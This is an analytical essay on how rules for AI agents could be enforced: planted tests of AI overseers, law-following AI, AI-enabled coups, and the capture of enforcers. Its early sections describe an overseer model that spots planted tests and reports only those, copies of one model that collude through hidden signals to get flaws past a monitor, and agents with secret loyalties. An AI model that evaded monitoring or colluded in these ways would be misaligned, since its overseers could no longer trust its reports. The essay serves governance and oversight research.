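People already test human monitors this way. Rahman mentions airport screening machines that superimpose images of bombs on real luggage, and police investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. An enforcer could test an AI overseer by planting a violation in the records, such as a forged payment approval, and checking whether the overseer reports it. The reward can't be a wage, so it has to be something that shapes the overseer's behaviour, such as a training signal or continued use.

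Greenblatt and colleagues proposed something similar in *AI Control* (2023). A model checks code written by another copy of itself, and researchers add samples with deliberate flaws to catch a checker that ignores them. But the copy writing the code could mark the flaws it inserts with a hidden signal, and the checker could then ignore only those without being caught.

The method works only while the overseer can't distinguish a test from a real case. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Suppose that a share s of the breaches an overseer sees are planted, and that it classifies each case as planted or real with accuracy a. It gains H by staying silent about a real breach and loses L by staying silent about a planted one. It reports the cases that look real only if

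$$\frac{L}{H} \ge \frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Share of breaches that are planted | Overseer can only guess (a = 0.5) | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |

If half of the breaches are planted and the overseer correctly tells planted from real 90% of the time, only one in ten of the breaches that look real to it is a test. The penalty for failing to report a planted breach must then be nine times what the overseer gains by hiding a real one. There is a limit to what an overseer can lose, so planted breaches stop working once it is accurate enough, however many the enforcer adds.

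By mid-2025, models were already fairly good at recognising when they were being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Current models may do better, although recognising a typical benchmark question is easier than spotting one forged entry in a genuine log.

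An AI that mistakes real situations for tests doesn't always do harm. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while claiming to be in a simulation, but an overseer that takes every breach for a test will report all of them. An overseer that can tell which breaches are real is more dangerous, because it could report only the tests. An enforcer can make the tests harder to recognise by basing them on past breaches and changing only the names and dates. The online marketplace Mechanical Turk tests people in a similar way, according to Rahman, by mixing in images whose quality is already known. But tests based on past breaches include only those that someone has already caught, so they can't show whether the overseer would report a new kind.

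An enforcer with access to the overseer's internals could also suppress the overseer's internal signs of being tested, to see whether it reports breaches only when it suspects a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing such signs in the model, which then misbehaved more often in some cases. But the method depends on finding all the relevant signs, and nobody can yet confirm that they have.

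### AI systems that obey the law unenforced

Developers could instead try to build the intervenor. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law even when the people they work for ask them to. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them rights. Earlier proposals had programmers translate a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so developers could train them to obey the law in general.

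The article contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal and obey the law only when it suits that principal. A henchman may look law-abiding for a long time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. The article's case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to prevent abuse. It suggests requiring anyone who wants to use an agent in a government role to show first that the agent follows the law.

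This would supply an enforcer that needs no enforcement, but it depends on the agent's values. Training may fail to produce the right ones, and *Law-Following AI* itself accepts that loyal agents are not guaranteed to follow the law by default. Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to check an agent before its release, since a henchman that recognizes a test has good reason to refuse illegal orders during it.

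An agent that obeys every valid law does not protect against a ruler who can change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are usually harder to change than ordinary rules. It leaves open which other laws should bind agents and how much legal risk an agent may take when the law is unclear. Developers would have to settle these questions in training, which would give them some of the influence that judges have now.

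Still, the agent doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A person who wants to misuse a government agency would have to get past its AI staff as well as its auditors and the courts. Relying on the agent's values becomes dangerous when everyone trusts it so much that the other checks disappear.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Hume's answer to the regress depends on rulers needing other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need, because a leader who replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer have to persuade those people. They also warn that someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone, and that a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

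In the example with groups A and B, the ruler fell if both resisted, because he needed at least one of them to govern. If AI systems collect the taxes and guard the buildings, joint resistance may no longer remove him. In that case, a constitution would still help the groups agree on what counts as an abuse, but they would have no way to punish or stop it.

One reply is that people were never a very reliable restraint. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and the army went in anyway. In Moscow two years later, special forces commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal stopped the abuse only when enough of the people the leaders needed refused.

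AI systems might do better on this point, because copies of one model tend to act alike. Suppose that each of 100 officers has a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99%, but on average only five would refuse, and a leader can usually replace that many. If 100 copies of a model hold those posts instead, and there is an 80% chance that the developer has trained the model to refuse, then there is an 80% chance that all 100 refuse. That would be a far stronger check than a few dissenting officers. But there is also a 20% chance that none refuse, and the leader may be able to find out whether the model would refuse by testing it in private.

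Another reply is that AI systems would still depend on people for a long time. Someone has to run power stations, repair data centres and load weapons, and software can't arrest a crowd. Those workers could strike, just as soldiers can refuse orders. Their ability to strike is a real restraint, but it weakens as robots improve, and it does little against a seizure of power that is over before the workers agree to act.

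Davidson and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to share access to the most powerful systems among several parties. They also suggest that governments buy AI from more than one provider, so that no single company's hidden instructions reach every office. Each measure is meant to recreate some of the independence that a large human workforce has without anyone planning it.

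A government could also keep people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as those that authorise the use of force or certify elections. Those officials would be slower than software and sometimes wrong, and every administration could save money by automating one more post. A rule that reserves these posts for people therefore needs enforcement as well. The rule has to be in place while leaders still depend on the people who would resist its repeal.

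## Whether each strategy only moves the capture problem up a level

A rule that reserves certain posts for people needs an enforcer, and so do resource caps, AI overseers and common funds. Anyone who wants to escape the original enforcer can try to capture the new one instead. The objection to all three strategies has three premises:

1. Each strategy works by giving someone more power than the agents have.
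2. That power is worth capturing.
3. Whoever holds it is no harder to capture than the original enforcer.

If all three are true, the strategy seems to gain nothing. This objection differs from the guardian regress, which is about whether anyone can sanction the last enforcer in a chain. It applies even when someone can, because an extra enforcer may make the whole system easier to capture.

### Who would want the new powers

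| New power | How agents could capture it | How developers could | How a government could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administering a resource cap | Steal the keys that renew chip licences | Supply the figures behind the limit, or offer its officials jobs | Order an exemption for its own projects |
| Building, updating and directing AI enforcers | Help to write the rules the enforcers apply | Train in a secret loyalty, or release a lenient update | Choose which laws to enforce, and against whom |
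| Running a coalition or common fund | Persuade the coordinator, or pose as members | Threaten to withdraw a large contribution | Take control of compulsory payments |

Developers are probably the most likely to capture a cap, because an exemption becomes more valuable the better the cap works. If every other developer must stay below 10²⁴ operations, one with permission to use 10²⁵ can train with ten times as much computing power as its rivals. A developer may not need to bribe the administrator's officials, because they depend on the developer's measurements to keep the limit up to date.

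Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents. A company could have its agents enforce or ignore particular laws to suit its business, and an authoritarian government could use them against dissenters. Agents could also gain influence themselves. Kolt's example is an agent that helps to regulate cryptocurrency and relaxes the rules on its own transactions. He also points out that several Claude models and five employees co-authored Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which guides the model's behaviour. Anthropic invited the models to contribute, so this is evidence that they had an opportunity to influence the rules, not that they captured the process.

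Developers already have the access that other captors would need. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists company executives and foreign states among those who might subvert AI systems, and warns that executives could face exceptional temptation during a sudden jump in capability. It also ranks making a model less reliable as easier than giving it a sophisticated secret loyalty. This makes enforcement easier to undermine, because a captor who only wants a monitor to miss breaches can simply make it less reliable.

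Someone trying to capture AI enforcers could also capture many at once, because one update can change a thousand copies of a model overnight, whereas human inspectors would have to be bribed one by one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce, and that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If regulators buy from the same three companies, a handful of executives could influence most AI enforcement.

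Making payments to a common fund compulsory shifts the risk of capture from large contributors to the government. Suppose a fund receives 100 a year and needs 80 to operate, and one cloud provider pays 40. If payment is voluntary, the provider can close the fund by leaving, so staff have a reason to overlook breaches by the provider's agents. If a government makes payment compulsory, the provider loses that threat, but the government can then pressure the fund.

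### How exposed the officials at the top are

The third premise is most plausible if agents can change the minds of the people in charge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments involving 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

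In the first experiment, AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further. Debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished about 4 points behind the AI.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, which cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

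In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked whether they wanted to donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21p.

These people were paid survey participants, whereas an official deciding on an exemption has colleagues, legal advice and a career to protect. AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading doesn't help much if an official signs the exemption on the day of the conversation.

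The experiments suggest that officials could remove an AI's advantage in speed and volume by accepting only short written submissions and waiting before replying. They would still face an advocate as persuasive as a coached champion debater. They could ask another AI to argue the opposite case, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying these systems could bias these debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

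### Powers to stop and powers to command

Some powers are much more useful to a captor than others, but the second premise treats them all as equally worth capturing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber-attack on an automated army could disable its weapons or give the attacker control of them. An office that can only switch the army off is less worth capturing, because the captor couldn't use the weapons. Similarly, an official who can let chip licences lapse can stop someone else's training run but can't use those chips to train a model.

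This difference can defeat the objection even if the third premise is true. Suppose an enforcer has a 10% chance of being captured, and a new body above it independently has the same chance. When the new body is honest, it notices and stops a captured enforcer 80% of the time.

If the new body can command the enforcer, anyone who captures it can misuse the enforcer's powers. The chance of misuse rises from 0.1 to

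$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.118$$

If the new body can only stop the enforcer, misuse requires a captured enforcer and a new body that is also captured or fails to notice. The chance is then

$$0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.028$$

So a body that can only stop the enforcer makes misuse much less likely, even though it is no harder to capture than the enforcer. However, a developer that wants its agents left alone benefits if the new body stops honest enforcement. That developer can succeed by capturing the new body, or by capturing the enforcer without an honest new body catching it, so its chance of success is again 0.118. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on whether the captor wants to use the enforcer's power or just avoid it.

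An official who has the power to shut systems down can also use it to make threats. For example, an official who can shut down any hospital's computers can demand favours from every hospital. The threat works best when the official can choose one target and spare the rest. Officials are less able to extract favours if they can only halt all training runs above a certain size, including those of a developer that has captured the office. They are less able still if the halt expires after a week unless a separate body renews it. But general halts hurt honest users, so officials may hesitate to order one when it is needed.

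### Smaller, slower and simpler

The upper level may also be harder to capture, contrary to the third premise. A monitor may read a million actions a day, while the board that decides on permanent shutdowns may hear only ten cases a year. The board can therefore meet in person and spend a week on each case, and outsiders can read every decision. An attacker who controls the monitoring software gains no direct control over the board.

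Each of these strengths has a drawback. A board of twelve is easier to capture than a large inspectorate because there are fewer people to bribe. A week is far too long in an emergency such as the Hugging Face attack.

A more serious problem is that the board relies on someone below to choose and summarise its ten cases. Anyone who captures the monitor can leave out the case that matters, however honest the board is. The board could instead check raw records chosen at random. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one hidden breach if 10% of records contain one, but only a 2% chance if one in a thousand does. The members would also have to recognise the breach.

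Another way to make capture harder is to put a different kind of enforcer at the upper level. An attacker who can change an AI enforcer with a software update would need another method, such as threatening family, to control a human judge. But if either enforcer can decide a case alone, the attacker needs to capture only the easier one. Some attackers can also capture both. For example, a government might order a company to change its program and then appoint a friendly judge.

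### When moving the problem shrinks it

Capture becomes a smaller problem if the risk falls quickly enough from each level to the next. As an illustration, suppose the chance of capture is 0.1 at the first level and halves at each further level. The chances add up to

$$0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2$$

The chance that someone captures at least one level is therefore at most 0.2, however long the chain is and even if the captures are not independent. The table gives the chance for other rates of change, assuming that captures are independent.

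| Risk at each further level | 2 levels | 5 levels | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 14.5% | 18.2% | 18.7% |
| Falls by a fifth | 17.2% | 29.5% | 40.2% |
| Stays the same | 19.0% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Rises by a fifth | 20.8% | 55.5% | 100% |

Even in the top row, every added level increases the chance that someone captures at least one. A new level is worth having only if it prevents more misuse than it makes possible. In the earlier example, a body that commands the enforcer reduces the chance of misuse only if its own chance of being captured is below about 0.082. If that chance is 0.05, the chance of misuse falls from 0.1 to 0.069.

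The risk won't necessarily halve, because higher levels are also worth more to an attacker. In the ratio form of the contest success function with m = 1, a defender who puts in 9 units of effort against an attacker's 1 loses 10% of the time. If the attacker puts in 2 units at the next level because it is worth more, the defender needs 38 units, more than four times as many as before, to cut the risk to 5%.

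An enforcer could estimate how quickly the risk falls by staging attempts at capture. Testers would try to bribe, deceive or hack each level, using the same budget for each, and count their successes. Criminal convictions are a poorer guide, because few convictions at the top may mean either that senior officials are honest or that nobody investigates them.

The top level is also the hardest to measure, because so few people work there. If testers make 20 independent attempts to capture a board and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and members may well recognise the later attempts as tests. Testers would also need to repeat the tests as agents become more persuasive.

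### An enforcer too far ahead

An enforcer's lead in capability can be dangerous even if nobody captures the enforcer. *Superintelligence and Law* warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even the smallest breach. People could no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it, and those who wanted to challenge it might be punished before they reached a court. Tools that catch every fraud by an AI agent would be welcome, but they could also make a government almost impossible to oppose.

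Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model how such a lead grows. The elite that controls a state builds up its capacity to tax, administer and coerce, which they call s. Society builds up its capacity to organise and resist, which they call x. Both range from 0 to 1. When the two sides clash, the state wins with probability

$$P = H(s - x)$$

where H rises with the state's lead and allows for luck. This is a difference form of the contest success function. An extra unit of capacity changes the odds most when the sides are evenly matched, so both have the strongest reason to invest then. Capacity also decays without investment, and a side that has fallen below a certain level finds it more expensive to rebuild.

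As an invented example, suppose an extra unit of capacity is worth 1 minus the gap between the state's capacity and society's, and each side builds only when that exceeds the 0.6 needed to maintain the unit. If the state is at 0.8 and society at 0.5, an extra unit is worth 0.7, so both keep building until they reach 1. If the state is at 0.9 and society at 0.4, an extra unit is worth only 0.5, so both cut back. If rebuilding also becomes harder below 0.3, society falls faster once it passes that point and ends at 0, while the state settles at 0.4.

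The model has three stable outcomes: a despotic state that dominates society, a weak state that society dominates, and an "inclusive" state in which both are strong. The effect of strengthening the state depends on the starting point. With the same parameters, adding 0.2 to the state's strength keeps it from becoming weak if it starts at 0.35 against a society at 0.8, but makes it despotic if it starts at 0.8 against a society at 0.5. Giving enforcers better AI could likewise rescue a weak regulator in one country and free a government from restraint in another.

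Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate despotism with Prussia. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, persuaded an assembly to grant him 530,000 thalers in taxes over six years, to be collected by his own officials. This let him start building a bureaucracy. He was soon taxing without the assemblies' consent, and by 1659 they dealt only with local matters. Switzerland is their inclusive example. Its first three cantons had agreed in 1291 to accept no judge who had paid for the office or came from outside, an early rule against capture. In Montenegro, clans rose against a new tax in 1853, and a member of one of them killed the prince in 1860. A central state hardly developed there before the twentieth century.

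In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a despotic state ends up with less capacity than an inclusive one because it no longer has to compete with society. They estimate that taxes in 1860 were about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Swiss figure is partly a guess, because they found no records of total local taxes and inferred them from much later data. But a despotic government that enforces rules on AI agents might keep building its capacity, because the agents would still threaten it. The model doesn't cover this case because it includes only the state and society.

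One way out in the model is for both sides to care enough about the future. The inclusive outcome is then the only stable one, wherever they start. This may not help much with AI, because officials facing an election and companies racing competitors have reasons to be impatient.

### Whether any margin is safe on both sides

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the same idea to AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives only while state and society stay roughly in balance. AI could upset that balance by strengthening state surveillance, or by giving companies and other groups the means to ignore the state. Both could happen at once if a government gained power over its citizens while losing it over the best-equipped companies.

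A balance of power between state and society isn't enough if both are weak. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the strength of each over time in several countries. Britain and the United States end inside the corridor, with both sides strong. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as the state pulls ahead of society. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores about 3.2 on both measures, so the two sides are even, but the state is too weak to govern well. These scores are weak support for the theory, because the language models may have learned the book's conclusions in training. The paper also places a peak in Congolese state power under Mobutu before a collapse around 1960, although he didn't take full control until 1965.

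An enforcer of rules on AI agents must be strong enough to deter the agents and weak enough for the public to restrain. In the earlier case with a sanction of 300, a gain of 100 and certain detection, the enforcer needed at least half the agents' strength. Suppose the public can restrain an enforcer with up to four times the public's own strength.

| Agents' strength | Public's strength | Least the enforcer needs | Most the public can restrain | Safe range |
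|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 to 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 40 | Exactly 40 |
| 160 | 10 | 80 | 40 | None |
| 160 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 80 to 160 |

A safe margin can therefore exist, but it disappears if agents improve and the public doesn't. It also depends on the gain from breaking the rule. When that gain was 270, the enforcer needed nine times the agents' strength. Against agents with a strength of 20, the enforcer would need a strength of 180, far more than a public with a strength of 10 could restrain.

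The public could become stronger if courts, journalists and campaign groups had AI as good as the enforcer's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that one party can gain control without another losing it. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technology and new forms of citizen participation. But the public would also need the will to act together, which better software may not provide.

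The other way to widen the range is to use powers that restrain agents much more than they restrain people. A limit on large clusters of chips hardly affects anyone's freedom to speak or protest. Monitoring everything an agent does is riskier, because an agent that handles someone's letters, money and medical appointments keeps a detailed record of that person's life.
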